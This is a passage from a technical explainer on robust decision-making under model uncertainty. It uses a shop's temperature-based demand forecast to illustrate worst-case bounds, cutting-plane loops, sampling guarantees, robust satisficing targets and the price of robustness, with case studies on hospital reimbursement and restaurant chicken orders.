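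and the smallest has a minus sign in place of the plus. If the shop again describes each line by its prediction at 20 °C and its slope, A has 1 and 25 on its diagonal and ν is (1, 15). Then νᵀA⁻¹ν = 1 + 225/25 = 10, and √(20 × 10) = 14.14, the half-width found earlier.

The calculation also identifies the worst model. The lowest prediction comes from

β̂ − √(ε / νᵀA⁻¹ν) × A⁻¹ν

which for the shop is a line that predicts 98.59 units at 20 °C and rises by 3.15 per degree. Turbal and colleagues note that the expensive part, inverting a matrix, happens only once per fitted model. With p coefficients it takes on the order of p³ steps, and each new query point then takes only about p².

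The formula works for totals as well as single predictions. Suppose a warehouse supplies two branches, one where tomorrow will be 35 °C and one where it will be 5 °C, and the same line describes demand at both. The fitted total is 160 + 40 = 200. Each branch's prediction could be off by 14.14, so adding the two ranges gives 200 ± 28.28. But a line that predicts too little at 35 °C predicts too much at 5 °C. For the total, ν is (2, 0) and the half-width is √(20 × 4) = 8.94, less than a third of 28.28. Intervals built separately for each quantity, as in Tulabandhula and Rudin's method, don't account for this cancellation because they allow a different line for each branch.

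Sometimes the decision determines ν. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a firm chooses which areas to open stores in and wants total demand to reach a target under every near-optimal model. The variables representing its choice then appear inside the square root. This gives a second-order cone constraint, which requires the length of a vector to be at most the value of a linear expression. Commercial solvers handle such constraints routinely.

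### Other convex losses

For other losses the set is no longer an ellipsoid, but a similar result holds if the loss is convex. It uses two functions. The support function of a set gives, for any weights ν, the largest value of νᵀβ over the set, which is exactly what the shop needs. The convex conjugate of the training loss L gives the largest amount by which νᵀβ can exceed L(β) when β can be anything at all:

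L*(ν) = maximum over all β of [ νᵀβ − L(β) ]

The conjugate is easier to compute because it puts no limit on the loss. Zhu and colleagues' Proposition 3 obtains the support function from it:

largest νᵀβ in the set = minimum over μ > 0 of [ μ(L(β̂) + ε) + μL*(ν/μ) ]

The number μ ≥ 0 is a weight on loss. Every model in the set has a loss of at most L(β̂) + ε, so adding μ × (L(β̂) + ε − L(β)) to νᵀβ cannot decrease it. Maximising the sum over all β gives the expression in brackets, which is therefore an upper bound on νᵀβ over the set for any such μ. When the loss is convex and ε is positive, the lowest of these bounds equals the maximum of νᵀβ over the set.

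For the shop, the expression in brackets is 160 + 20μ + 2.5/μ. Setting μ to 1 gives a bound of 182.5, setting it to 0.2 gives 176.5, and the best value, about 0.354, gives 174.14. A solver that stops before finding the best μ still returns a safe answer, but a more cautious one than necessary. The best μ also measures how sensitive the worst case is to the tolerance ε. Raising ε from 20 to 21 would raise the highest prediction by about 0.35 units.

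Their Proposition 2 extends this to costs that are concave in the coefficients instead of linear. Take any linear function of β that is never below the cost. Its largest value over the set is an upper bound on the worst-case cost, and the smallest such bound equals the worst-case cost. The solver can choose the decision, the linear function and the multiplier μ together, so a single constraint with a few extra unknowns replaces the infinite list of constraints.

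Zhu and colleagues work out the formula for several common ways of fitting a model:

- For least squares, it gives the same answer as the closed form, with the tolerance stated for the sum of squared errors.
- For LASSO, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, it produces linear and second-order cone constraints.
- For linear regression by maximum likelihood with normal noise of unknown variance, the set is again an ellipsoid. A tolerance of r lets the mean squared error rise by a factor of e²ʳ, so the shop's ε of 20 corresponds to an r of 0.024.
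- For logistic and Poisson regression, the constraints contain exponentials. Solvers for such constraints could not handle problems of the size they wanted, so they approximated each exponential with second-order cones. In one version, 15 extra variables and 16 constraints keep the relative error near 6 in a million.

Support vector machines also have a convex loss. *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (Coker, Rudin and King, 2018) uses duality to find the highest and lowest scores that any support vector machine below a loss limit can give a new case. In one example with a 5% tolerance, the score ranged from about 0.4 to 1.6. Every model within that tolerance put the case in the same class, so a decision that depended only on the class was safe.

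The concavity condition excludes some ordinary problems. The shop's cost is convex in demand, with one slope when it orders too much and another when it orders too little. The shop avoided the difficulty by treating the two slopes separately. But with 20 products, each of which may or may not sell out, there are 2²⁰ (more than a million) combinations, each with a different formula for total profit. *An exact approach for a class of robust nonlinear optimization problems* (2024) tackles problems of this kind by combining the method described next with branch and bound, which divides the set into regions and discards those that cannot contain the worst case.

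### Adding one model at a time

Cutting planes avoid the infinite list in a different way, by generating constraints only as the decision needs them. The procedure is a loop:

1. Choose the best decision for a short list of models.
2. Search the whole near-optimal set for the model that hurts this decision most.
3. If that model is no worse than those on the list, stop. Otherwise add it and return to step 1.

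For example, under the worst-case regret rule, the shop starts with only the fitted line on its list and orders 160, which has no regret under that line. It then searches the ellipse. The lowest line gives a regret of 160 − 145.86 = 14.14 and the highest gives 3 × (174.14 − 160) = 42.43, so the shop adds the highest line to its list.

In the second round, the shop balances the fitted line against the highest one. The regrets q − 160 and 3 × (174.14 − q) are equal at an order of 170.61, where both are 10.61. The shop searches again and finds that the lowest line gives a regret of 24.75 at this order, so it adds that line too.

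| Round | Predictions on the list | Order | Largest regret on the list | Largest regret in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 | 0 | 42.43 |
| 2 | 160, 174.14 | 170.61 | 10.61 | 24.75 |
| 3 | 145.86, 160, 174.14 | 167.07 | 21.21 | 21.21 |

In the third round the search finds nothing worse, and the order is 167.07, the same as the shop calculated before. The last two columns show how close the loop is to finishing. No order can have a worst-case regret below the figure in the first of these columns, because a short list leaves out constraints. The current order's worst-case regret is at most the figure in the second. If the shop had stopped after two rounds, it would have known that its order's worst-case regret was at most 14.14 above the lowest possible.

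Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, show that the loop converges to the best worst-case decision if the search in step 2 is exact. Bertsimas and Boucher give the conditions for this: the range of decisions is bounded, and the constraint's value cannot change arbitrarily fast as the decision changes. The loop often needs few rounds. Bonasera and Pisinger (2026), in *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization*, use a version of it for regression trees. In the runs on artificial data that this version solved, it needed a median of two searches and a maximum of 69.

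Each round can still take a lot of computation, since it solves one full optimisation problem for the decision and another for the worst model. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (2016) replaces these solutions with gradient-based updates that need much less computation.

### Sampling the models

If the set has no convenient formula, an analyst can draw models from it at random and protect the decision against only those models. Tulabandhula and Rudin suggest a similar shortcut for awkward uncertainty sets, but they draw possible outcomes, rather than models, uniformly from the set. They cite Calafiore and Campi (2005) for the method.

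The guarantee rests on a short argument. Suppose the problem is convex with d unknowns, and the analyst draws N + 1 models independently. At most d of their constraints determine the solution, so removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. The last model drawn is no more likely than the rest to be one of those d, so the chance that it would break a solution based on the first N is at most d/(N + 1). The shop's problem has two unknowns, the order and the level of regret it guarantees, so with 99 sampled lines the guarantee fails for a newly drawn line at most 2% of the time.

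That figure is an average over possible samples, and an unlucky sample can give a worse result. To be 95% confident that the guarantee fails for at most 5% of lines, the shop would need 799 draws according to a simple extension of this argument. An exact calculation for its problem reduces that number to 93.

The guarantee is weaker than protection against every model because it covers only a share of the models and doesn't limit the regret under the rest. This matters most for models with many coefficients. Suppose the shop's model had 100 coefficients and the true range of predictions were still 145.86 to 174.14. As explained earlier, 100 models drawn evenly from such a set typically reach only a quarter of the way to each end, so they would predict between about 156.5 and 163.5. The shop would order about 162 and calculate a largest regret of about 5, but the largest regret over the full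 set would be about 37. The 2% guarantee would still be true, since it depends on the number of unknowns in the decision, not the number of coefficients in the model.

The 2% applies to lines drawn uniformly from the ellipse. The true line was not drawn that way and may be one that breaks the guarantee, so the 2% is not the probability that the shop's result will fall short of the guarantee tomorrow. If the analyst obtains the sample by retraining a neural network, the guarantee applies to further networks trained in the same way. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that such a sample contains only the near-optimal models that the training procedure can reach.

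Collections of published methods can be just as misleading. Coker and colleagues re-examined a dataset on winged aphids that researchers had used to compare ways of choosing four informative measurements out of 19. Fourteen published methods had chosen only 15 of the 19 measurements between them, and their losses differed by up to 7.65 on a scale from 0 to 100. Coker and colleagues checked all 3,876 possible sets of four and found that more than 92% had a loss within 7.65 of the best. Each of the 19 measurements appeared in at least one set within 1.66 of the best.

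### When the search for the worst model stops early

All these methods except sampling need to find the worst model, or at least a bound on its harm. Finding that model exactly is generally intractable for neural networks. Analysts usually start from a trained network and change its weights step by step, increasing the harm while keeping the loss within the tolerance. The search stops when no small change within the tolerance increases the harm, which can happen far from the real worst case.

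The same failure can occur in the shop's two-coefficient problem. At an order of 160, regret is zero under the fitted line and rises as the prediction moves away in either direction. A step-by-step search that starts slightly below the fitted line moves down to a prediction of 145.86, where regret is 14.14, and stops. It misses the regret of 42.43 in the other direction.

In a cutting-plane loop, this mistake affects the decision. The shop adds the lowest line to its list and balances it against the fitted line, which gives an order of 156.46 and a regret of 10.61. If the next search also goes downwards, it finds nothing worse and the loop ends. The shop believes its largest regret is 10.61, but under the highest line it is 53.03, so the order of 160 that it started with was safer. Searching from several starting points would solve the problem here, but a network with millions of weights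 has far too many directions to try.

An unfinished search, like a sample, can underestimate the worst-case loss but never overestimate it, so a decision may look safer than it is. The Lagrangian dual bound may instead overestimate the loss. It remains valid when the loss is non-convex, but only if the analyst can maximise exactly over all the weights, which is usually as hard as completing the search.

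Turbal and colleagues showed how large the difference can be by testing methods that advise people how to change a neural network's decision about them. Advice passed if it worked for every network in a test set. On a diabetes dataset, advice from an existing method called ROAR passed 86% of the time when the test networks came from random retraining, 40% when they came from dropout, and 31% when they came from adversarial weight perturbation, which deliberately searches for disagreement. The average size of ROAR's recommended change was the same in all three tests. The researchers' own method, ElliCE, passed at least 98% of the time in each test but recommended larger changes. Even the harshest test examines only some of the near-optimal networks, so 98% is an upper limit on how often ElliCE's advice would work for all of them.

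Exact answers are possible for some discrete models. Vidal and Ferry describe integer programs that compute certified ranges for decision diagrams and for scoring systems, which add up points for each characteristic. Such solvers return both the worst model found so far and a bound on how bad any model could be. If the solver runs out of time, the analyst should use the bound.

### Checking a claimed worst case

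Anyone who receives a supposedly robust decision can check it without repeating all the work.

1. Confirm the class, the loss and the tolerance. If someone treats a tolerance of 20 on the average squared error as a tolerance on the sum over 20 days, the shop's half-width shrinks from 14.14 to 3.16.
2. Ask for the worst model itself and recompute its loss. The shop's lowest line differs from the fitted one by 1.41 units at 20 °C and 0.85 in slope, which adds 2 + 18 = 20 to the mean squared error, exactly the amount allowed.
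3. Find out whether the reported worst case is exact, an upper bound on the harm, or only the worst that a search happened to find. In the last case, it is not a guarantee.
4. For a cutting-plane solution, compare the worst case on the final list with the worst case in the whole set. A small gap means little if the search behind the second figure was not exact.
5. For a sampled solution, ask how the analyst drew the models, how many there were, and what share of models the guarantee leaves out.
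6. Try to break the decision with a different search from new starting points. One near-optimal model that does more harm refutes the claim, while a failed attempt proves nothing.
7. Check whether the cost calculation includes outcome noise. Bonasera and Pisinger warn that using only a tree's average prediction can understate the expected cost and make a guarantee invalid. If the fitted line is right and the shop orders 160, its regret is zero when it ignores noise. With normal noise of 20 units, unsold stock and missed sales cost it about 32 on average.

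## Fixing a target and maximising the tolerance

So far the shop has set a tolerance and then looked for the best order. It can instead name a profit it would accept and find the order that reaches that profit for the largest tolerance. Zhu and colleagues proposed this method, which they call joint estimation and robustness optimization. The older info-gap theory ranks decisions in a similar way.

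### How the reversed problem works

For a target profit τ, the shop solves

maximise ε, such that some order q has profit(q, f) ≥ τ for every line f in the near-optimal set

Suppose the shop wants to earn at least 420 tomorrow, again ignoring outcome noise. An order of q earns at most 3q, so the shop must order at least 140 units. An order of exactly 140 earns 420 if average demand at 35 °C is at least 140. The lowest prediction in the set, 160 − √(10ε), falls to 140 at ε = 40, as it did for the supply contract, so the largest tolerance is 40. The ordinary order of 160 earns at least 420 only if average demand is at least 145, so its tolerance is 22.5.

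Larger problems rarely have such a formula, but binary search works because enlarging the set can never raise the guaranteed profit. The shop starts with a range that must contain the answer, say 0 to 100, and solves the ordinary worst-case problem at the midpoint. It keeps the upper half if the guaranteed profit meets the target and the lower half otherwise.

| Tolerance tried | Best guaranteed profit | Meets 420? | Range left |
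|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 413 | No | 0 to 50 |
| 25 | 433 | Yes | 25 to 50 |
| 37.5 | 422 | Yes | 37.5 to 50 |
| 43.75 | 417 | No | 37.5 to 43.75 |

Seven rounds locate the answer to within 1, and ten rounds to within 0.1. A target above 480 has no answer, because no order reaches it even under the fitted line.

The worst-case cost rule also gives an order of 140 at ε = 40. Fixing the target instead of the tolerance changes which number the shop has to specify, but it leads to the same family of orders.

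### Why a target can be easier to state

Zhu and colleagues argue that a cost target is more intuitive than the size of a set. Most shop owners, for example, know what they need to earn to cover the rent, but few could say whether a line with a mean squared error of 440 is still plausible. Zhu and colleagues also argue that the theoretical bounds for choosing the size are usually loose.

Some evidence suggests that managers think in targets. *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (Sim, Tang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 74 executive MBA students, over 90% of whom said that their companies set profit targets in every accounting period. It also cites a 1970 study which found that managers saw risk as the prospect of missing a target return. However, a familiar target may still be a poor guide to how much protection a decision needs.

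The next table gives the shop's order for several targets. The last column is the probability that average demand is high enough to meet the target, assuming a flat prior and a known noise variance.

| Target profit | Order | Largest tolerance | Probability of meeting the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 465 | 155 | 2.5 | 64% |
| 450 | 150 | 10 | 76% |
| 420 | 140 | 40 | 92% |
| 390 | 130 | 90 | 98% |

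The owner still has to choose a target, and without a particular reason to want 420 rather than 450, that choice is as arbitrary as picking a tolerance of 40 rather than 10. The owner can at least use the largest tolerance to spot a target that is too ambitious. For example, a tolerance of 2.5 offers very little protection with 20 days of records.

A fixed target can also make the shop ignore its forecast, because the order in the table is always the target divided by 3. If the fitted line predicted 250 units instead of 160, a shop with a target of 420 would still order 140. Its largest tolerance would rise to 1,210, and it would turn away over a hundred customers. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting the target relative to the best result under the fitted model, which avoids this problem. Setting it at 87.5% of that result gives a target of 420 for the original forecast and 656 for the higher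 one.

The percentage should depend on the amount of data. Sim and colleagues propose the target

best average reward on the data − χ × σ/√n

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the records and χ is a number that expresses how much confidence the user wants. If daily profit had a standard deviation of 45, a shop with 20 records and χ = 2 would set its target 20 below the best average. With 2,000 records, it would set it only 2 below. In the shop's problem, the largest tolerance is proportional to the square of this gap, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as the chi-squared tolerance does. But the user still has to choose χ.

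The best order depends on the kind of target as well as its level. If the shop limits its regret to 30 instead of requiring a profit of 420, the largest tolerance is still 40, but the order is 170 instead of 140.

Zhu and colleagues give an investment example in which the target decides which portfolio wins. With normally distributed returns, maximising the tolerance means choosing the portfolio with the highest value of

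(expected return − target) / standard deviation

This is the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of investment performance, with the target as the benchmark. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 6% and 4%. For a target of 5%, the ratios are 0.30 and 0.25, so the riskier portfolio has the higher ratio. For a target of 3%, they are 0.50 and 0.75, so the safer one does. An investor who is unsure about the target should check whether the choice changes within the range of targets they would accept.

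The shop may also not want the largest possible tolerance. Under the fitted line, the order of 140 earns 60 less than the ordinary order. If the shop settles for a tolerance of 30 instead of 40, it can order up to 150.7 units and still meet the target under every line in the set. That order earns 452 under the fitted line, so the shop recovers more than half of the lost profit by giving up a quarter of the tolerance. A sensible way to use the method is to find the largest tolerance first, then decide whether to accept a smaller one for more profit under the fitted line.

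### Setting hospital reimbursements

Zhu and colleagues tested their method on health insurance in the Chinese province of Anhui. The 26 hospitals in their data admitted 25,500 patients with cerebral infarction, a type of stroke, in 2015. The insurer chooses how much to reimburse per bed-day at each hospital. It wants to spend as little as possible, but the hospitals together must treat at least 25,500 patients, and the number at each hospital must stay between a lower and an upper limit.

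The number of patients depends on the reimbursement. Zhu and colleagues used a regression to predict a hospital's bed-days from its reimbursement, treatment costs, capacity and average length of stay. They fitted it to data from odd-numbered days and kept the even-numbered days for testing.

When they treated the fitted coefficients as exact, the cheapest plan cost about ¥91 million, 11% less than the current budget of ¥102 million. That plan saves money by only just meeting the requirements according to the regression, so a small error in a coefficient can violate one. For the robust plan, they set the budget at about ¥102 million and looked for the reimbursements that met every requirement with the largest possible tolerance.

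They then repeated the robust calculation for 15 budgets between ¥92.1 million and ¥104.9 million and counted how many constraints each plan violated on the test data. As the budget grew, the number of violations fell from 4 to 0 when they used Poisson regression, which suits whole-number data such as bed-days, and from 5 to 2 when they assumed normal noise.

The results show that plans become more reliable with a larger budget. They don't show how much of the improvement comes from the method, because Zhu and colleagues did not compare it with a simpler way of spending the extra money, such as raising every reimbursement by the same percentage. The test was also fairly easy, since odd and even days come from the same hospitals in the same year and the coefficients fitted to the two halves are similar. With normal noise, an extra ¥1,000 of reimbursement is associated with 151 more bed-days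 in the training data and 140 in the test data. Raising a hospital's reimbursement might not add that many bed-days, since hospitals with generous reimbursement may attract patients for other reasons.

The noise assumption also had a large effect on individual hospitals. One currently has 54% of its costs reimbursed. With the same budget of ¥102 million, the robust plan cut this to 40% under normal noise and raised it to 58.5% under Poisson regression. Maximising the tolerance within each class of models does not show which assumption is right.

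### Trees that share the same past days

Bonasera and Pisinger extended the reversed problem to regression trees. For each tree, they take the past days that fall in the same leaf as tomorrow and treat the demands on those days as equally likely outcomes for tomorrow. An order's expected cost is then the average of what it would have cost on those days. This accounts for outcome noise because it uses the individual demands instead of their average.

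If two trees put the same past days in tomorrow's leaf, every order has the same expected cost under both, however they sort the other days. Bonasera and Pisinger call the past days in that leaf the query neighbourhood. In one set of tests with 50 records, there were on average 1.2 million trees but only 6,215 neighbourhoods.

Each neighbourhood has an entry level, which is the excess loss of the best tree that produces it. As the tolerance rises, new neighbourhoods enter at these levels and nothing changes in between. The method therefore only has to check a finite list of tolerances.

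As a made-up example of the scan, suppose the shop wants its expected cost to be at most 26, where each missed sale costs 3 and each unsold unit costs 1.

| Demand on the past days in tomorrow's leaf | Entry level | Orders that meet the target | Orders still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 130, 150 | 0 | 132 to 156 | 132 to 156 |
| 130, 150, 170 | 8 | 152 to 176 | 152 to 156 |
| 140, 160, 180 | 15 | 162 to 186 | None |

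The best tree gives the first neighbourhood, where the cheapest order is 150. When the second neighbourhood is added, an order of 150 has an expected cost of 26.67 and misses the target, but orders from 152 to 156 still meet it. When the third is added, no order meets the target in all three neighbourhoods, so the scan stops. The shop can therefore meet its target for any tolerance below 15, but not at 15. From the orders that still work just below 15, Bonasera and Pisinger choose the one with the lowest expected cost under the best tree, which is 152.

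If no order meets the target even at a tolerance of zero, the problem has no solution. If an order meets the target for every neighbourhood, it meets it under every tree in the class.

To compute an entry level, the program follows tomorrow's path down the tree. Each question on the path sends some past days down the other branch. How the tree splits those days further does not affect tomorrow's leaf, so the program can find the best subtree for each group separately. The lowest loss for the path is the squared error in tomorrow's leaf, plus the penalty for the questions on the path, plus the losses of these best subtrees.

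The program uses the same cutting-plane loop as before, so it does not need to compute every entry level. Each pass adds the neighbourhood with the lowest entry level among those where the current order breaks the target. In tests with 200 records and trees of depth two, the loop needed an average of three neighbourhoods and 0.12 seconds, while listing all 141,351 neighbourhoods took 4.7 seconds.

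### Ordering chicken for a restaurant

Bonasera and Pisinger tested the method on 765 daily records of chicken demand at a restaurant in Stuttgart. They used the first 459 days for training, the next 153 to choose settings such as tree depth, and the last 153 for testing. The trees could use the weekday, the month, holidays and the weather. The costs were again 3 for each missed unit and 1 for each unsold one.

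The target was 18.07, the average cost on the 153 calibration days of always placing the single order that would have been cheapest over the training days.

| Method | Average order | Mean cost | Mean of the worst tenth of costs | Days out of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, largest tolerance | 36.9 | 13.8 | 51.3 | 21.6% |
| Best tree, all demands in the leaf | 34.9 | 13.9 | 55.9 | 28.8% |
| Best tree, average demand in the leaf | 29.4 | 17.9 | 72.1 | 59.5% |
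| Least squares, largest tolerance | 28.5 | 18.2 | 73.2 | 63.4% |
| Same order every day | 36.0 | 15.1 | 61.5 | 24.2% |

The first two rows give the most informative comparison. The robust orders tolerated 17.6% more excess loss on average than the best tree's orders. The mean of their worst tenth of costs was 8.3% lower, and the confidence interval for this difference excluded zero. The difference in mean cost was not statistically significant, and both methods kept the day's cost within the target on 81% of the test days.

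The 17.6% is weaker evidence than it looks. The method chooses each order to maximise the tolerance, so its tolerance can never be lower than that of the best tree's order. The tolerance rose on 71% of the test days and stayed the same on the rest. The lower cost on bad days is better evidence, since the method did not know demand on the test days.

Part of that improvement may come from ordering more, because running out costs three times as much as having stock left over. But larger orders can't explain all of it, because a fixed daily order was nearly as large on average and its worst tenth of costs was much higher. It would be useful to compare the robust orders with the best tree's orders plus two units, which would have the same average size. All the results assume that the restaurant knows the day's actual weather when it orders, but in practice it would have only a forecast.

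The least-squares row applies Zhu and colleagues' method to a linear model. This method ran out of stock on 63.4% of the test days, and its mean cost was above the target it was supposed to guarantee, because it protected the order against errors in predicted average demand but treated that average as the actual demand. Even if the prediction is exactly right, demand will be above average on roughly half of all days. The best tree had almost the same problem when it used only the average demand in the leaf, although that method made no attempt at robustness.

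The shop's calculation ignores noise in the outcomes. Its order of 140 meets the target of 420 for every line up to ε = 40 when there is no noise. With normal noise of 20 units, the order earns only 413 on average even if the fitted line is right, and the shop runs out on 84% of such days. Sim and colleagues make the same criticism of Zhu and colleagues' framework, which handles uncertainty in the estimates but not in the outcomes.

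### The order for 8 June 2015

On the first test day, the best tree recommended ordering 32 units, while the robust order was 36.2 units. The larger order raised the expected cost under the best tree by 6.19% and the excess loss at which the target fails by 21.1%. With the robust order, the target held under every tree whose loss was less than 15.6% above the lowest.

At the tolerance where the target failed, the complete list contained 26,940 neighbourhoods, but the program needed only five of them to find and certify the answer. The order is larger because one neighbourhood requires at least 36.2 units to meet the target. Once another neighbourhood enters, no order can meet the target, so the restaurant cannot get more protection. Even the cheapest order for that neighbourhood, 39 units, has an expected cost of 18.40, above the target of 18.07.

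A manager can learn more from the days in that last neighbourhood than from the tolerance alone. If they include a street festival that will not happen tomorrow, the manager could reasonably leave them out and run the calculation again. If they look like ordinary June days, the target is too strict for the evidence.

The guarantee applies to the recorded days and the trees the analyst allowed. Bonasera and Pisinger leave open when it also implies that the decision will meet its target on new days. A restrictive class of trees can make the guarantee look stronger than it is. When they required every leaf to contain at least 161 of the 459 training days, one order met the 8 June target under every allowed tree. But a tree with leaves that large can have at most two, so the order had to meet the target under very few trees.

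Deeper trees would give a richer class, but the computation soon becomes too large. In tests on artificial data with 200 records and four features, the program finished every run at depth two, 80% at depth three and none at depth four. Almost all the depth-four runs reached the limit of a million stored subtree results while the program was still looking for the single best tree, so a faster search for harmful neighbourhoods would help little.

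### Limiting how fast results fall below the target

When the shop maximises the tolerance, it ignores how an order performs beyond that tolerance. Two orders that both meet the target up to ε = 40 count as equally good, even if one loses money much faster beyond that point. *Robust Satisficing* introduced an alternative that limits how quickly performance falls below the target as reality moves away from the estimate.

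Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, give a version for a single forecast. Stated for profits, the rule chooses the decision with the smallest k for which

target − profit(q, D) ≤ k × distance between D and the forecast, for every possible demand D

The number k measures the decision's fragility. The decision must meet the target if the forecast is exactly right, because the distance is then zero. Otherwise it may miss the target by at most k for each unit of distance.

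The two approaches can lead to different choices. Suppose a supplier offers the shop a sale-or-return deal, charging 1.3 for each unit sold and taking back unsold units for free. If the shop takes plenty of stock, it earns 2.7 for every unit customers want.

| Demand | Profit from ordering 140 | Profit from sale or return |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 420 | 432 |
| 150 | 420 | 405 |
| 140 | 420 | 378 |
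| 100 | 260 | 270 |
| 0 | −140 | 0 |

With a target of 420, the deal misses the target once demand falls below 155.6, so its tolerance is only 2. A shop that maximises the tolerance therefore places the ordinary order of 140. But robust satisficing selects the deal, because its fragility is 420/160, or about 2.6, compared with 560/160 = 3.5 for the ordinary order.

That is a strange recommendation. The deal earns more than the order of 140 at the fitted prediction, but much less at 140 or 150 units. On the low side, it does better only if demand is below 108, which is 3.7 standard errors under the fitted prediction. The rule considers every possible demand, and here the case of no customers determines both fragilities. If the shop measures distance by excess loss, which grows with the square of the change in the prediction, extreme cases count for less. The fragilities become 0.5 for the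 order of 140 and 1.5 for the deal, so the rule now favours the order of 140. Robust satisficing doesn't require the shop to choose a tolerance, but the choice of distance measure can reverse the decision.

The original version compares whole distributions of outcomes, so it accounts for noise. It measures the distance between two distributions by how far probability would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other. Sim and colleagues add protection against errors in a regression. They first find how fragile the best decision is for the desired target. They then set a slightly lower target and consider only decisions whose fragility for that target is no greater than the level they found. From these, they choose the decision that depends least on the regression coefficients.

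For many problems, fixing a target can lead to the same decision as fixing a set. Wang, Ran and colleagues, in *On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing*, prove that a decision optimal for a set of distributions of fixed size is also a robust satisficing decision for some target. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar correspondence for sets of outcomes, when uncertainty affects only the objective and certain convexity and duality conditions hold. The shop's choice between two contracts is not convex, so their result does not cover it.

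Zhao and colleagues also give the target a statistical meaning. Like Bertsimas and Boucher, they use held-out records to find a level that a new distance will exceed at most, for example, 5% of the time. The shortfall from the target is then at most k times that level on at least 95% of days. For the shop's order of 140, with k = 3.5 and a level of 40 units, the bound on the shortfall is 140. This bound is cautious. If demand is within 40 units of the forecast, it is at least 120, and at 120 the order earns 340, which is only 80 below the target. But the bound applies to what customers actually buy, and it holds even if the fitted line is wrong, as long as the new day comes from the same process as the held-out records.

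## What the protection costs

An order that guards against every near-optimal line usually earns less than the ordinary order if the fitted line is right. To see how much less, measure cost by regret, the profit lost compared with perfect foresight. For the regret order of 167.07, with ε = 20 and no outcome noise, three quantities describe the trade:

- The gap between guarantee and promise is the protected order's worst cost minus the cost that the fitted model promises for the ordinary order. Here it is 21.21 − 0 = 21.21.
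- The price of robustness is the extra cost of the protected order if the fitted line is right. Here it is 7.07, because the order leaves 7.07 units unsold.
- The reduction in worst-case cost is what the shop gets in return. Here the worst cost falls from 42.43, for the ordinary order of 160, to 21.21.

The gap is how far results can fall short of the forecast. An owner should know it when drawing up a budget, but it is not itself a cost. The shop pays the full price of robustness whenever demand is 160 or below. When demand exceeds 161.8, the regret order earns up to 21.21 more than the ordinary order. This is why the regret order's average shortfall over repeated samples was 18, compared with 23 for the ordinary order.

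The order that maximises worst-case profit, 145.86, lowers expected profit under the fitted line by 42.43, or 8.8% of 480, compared with 1.5% for the regret order. It raises the lowest profit by 14.14, from 423 to 438, so the shop gives up 3 in expected profit for every 1 it adds to its lowest profit.

All these figures are multiples of √(10ε), the half-width of the range of predictions at 35 °C. The regret order's price is 0.5 times the half-width, its guaranteed cost is 1.5 times, and the worst-case profit order's price is 3 times.

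| Tolerance | Price of the regret order | Guaranteed cost of the regret order | Price of the worst-case profit order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 10.6 | 21.2 (4.4%) |
| 20 | 7.1 | 21.2 | 42.4 (8.8%) |
| 77 | 13.9 | 41.6 | 83.2 (17.3%) |
| 120 | 17.3 | 52.0 | 103.9 (21.7%) |

The costs grow with the square root of the tolerance ε, so quadrupling ε doubles them. With more records, the shop can reduce the costs by lowering its tolerance. With 2,000 days of records, the tolerance for 95% coverage of one prediction falls from 77 to 0.77, and the cost of protection with the regret order falls from 13.9 to 1.4.

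Ignoring outcome noise makes protection look more expensive than it is. If demand scatters around the line with a standard deviation of 20, a shop that trusts the fitted line should order 173.5 units. Minimising the largest regret in expected profit over the same set of lines raises that order only to 174.6. The larger order gives up 0.04 in expected profit if the fitted line is right, and it reduces the largest regret from 7.2 to 6.0. The order with the highest worst-case expected profit becomes 159.4, and the expected profit it gives up if the fitted line is right drops from 42.4 without noise to 7.2.

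The price falls because noise smooths the cost curve. Without noise, every unit ordered above the forecast costs 1 and every unit below it costs 3. With noise, expected cost is nearly flat around the best order, so a small change in the order adds almost nothing to it. The price of the worst-case profit order then grows roughly in proportion to ε, from 1.7 at ε = 5 to 7.2 at ε = 20. The restaurant's orders did account for noise, and Bonasera and Pisinger lowered the cost of its worst days without significantly changing the mean cost.

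### A budget for independent errors

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim made the term well known with their 2004 paper *The Price of Robustness*. They studied linear programs in which one constraint contains many uncertain coefficients. Soyster's method protects against all of them taking their worst values together, which is very unlikely if the errors are unrelated. Bertsimas and Sim let the user choose a budget of uncertainty, Γ, which is the number of coefficients that may take their worst values at once. If coefficient j has the estimate āⱼ and can be off by up to âⱼ, the constraint Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b becomes

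Σ āⱼxⱼ + [ largest total of âⱼ|xⱼ| over any Γ coefficients ] ≤ b

A budget of zero gives the ordinary problem, and a budget of n, the number of uncertain coefficients, gives Soyster's problem. The protected problem is still a linear program, so it is not much harder to solve than the ordinary one.

More than Γ coefficients may well turn out wrong, but the constraint will probably still hold, because some errors help and others hurt. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability of breaking the constraint is at most

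e^(−Γ²/2n)

Bertsimas and Sim also derive a sharper bound, approximately the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds (Γ − 1)/√n. The budget needed for a given level of safety therefore grows only as √n.

In one experiment, the task was to choose from 200 items to get the highest total value within a weight limit of 4,000, when each item's weight could be off by up to 10%.

| Budget Γ | Bound on the chance of exceeding the limit | Best total value | Value given up |
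|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No useful guarantee | 5,592 | 0 |
| 14.1 | 17.6% | 5,557 | 0.63% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 82.0 | 5 in a billion | 5,408 | 3.29% |
| 200 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Full protection reduces the value by 5.5%, but a budget of less than a fifth of the items reduces it by 1.54% and lowers the risk to 0.57%.

The bound depends on the errors being independent. That may be reasonable for the weights of separate items or the noise in demand on separate days, but it is wrong for errors in a fitted line. If the slope is too steep, the forecasts for all hot days are too high, so the errors don't cancel. A shop that applied this bound to its forecasts for a heatwave would think it was much safer than it was.

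### The worst case over reweighted records

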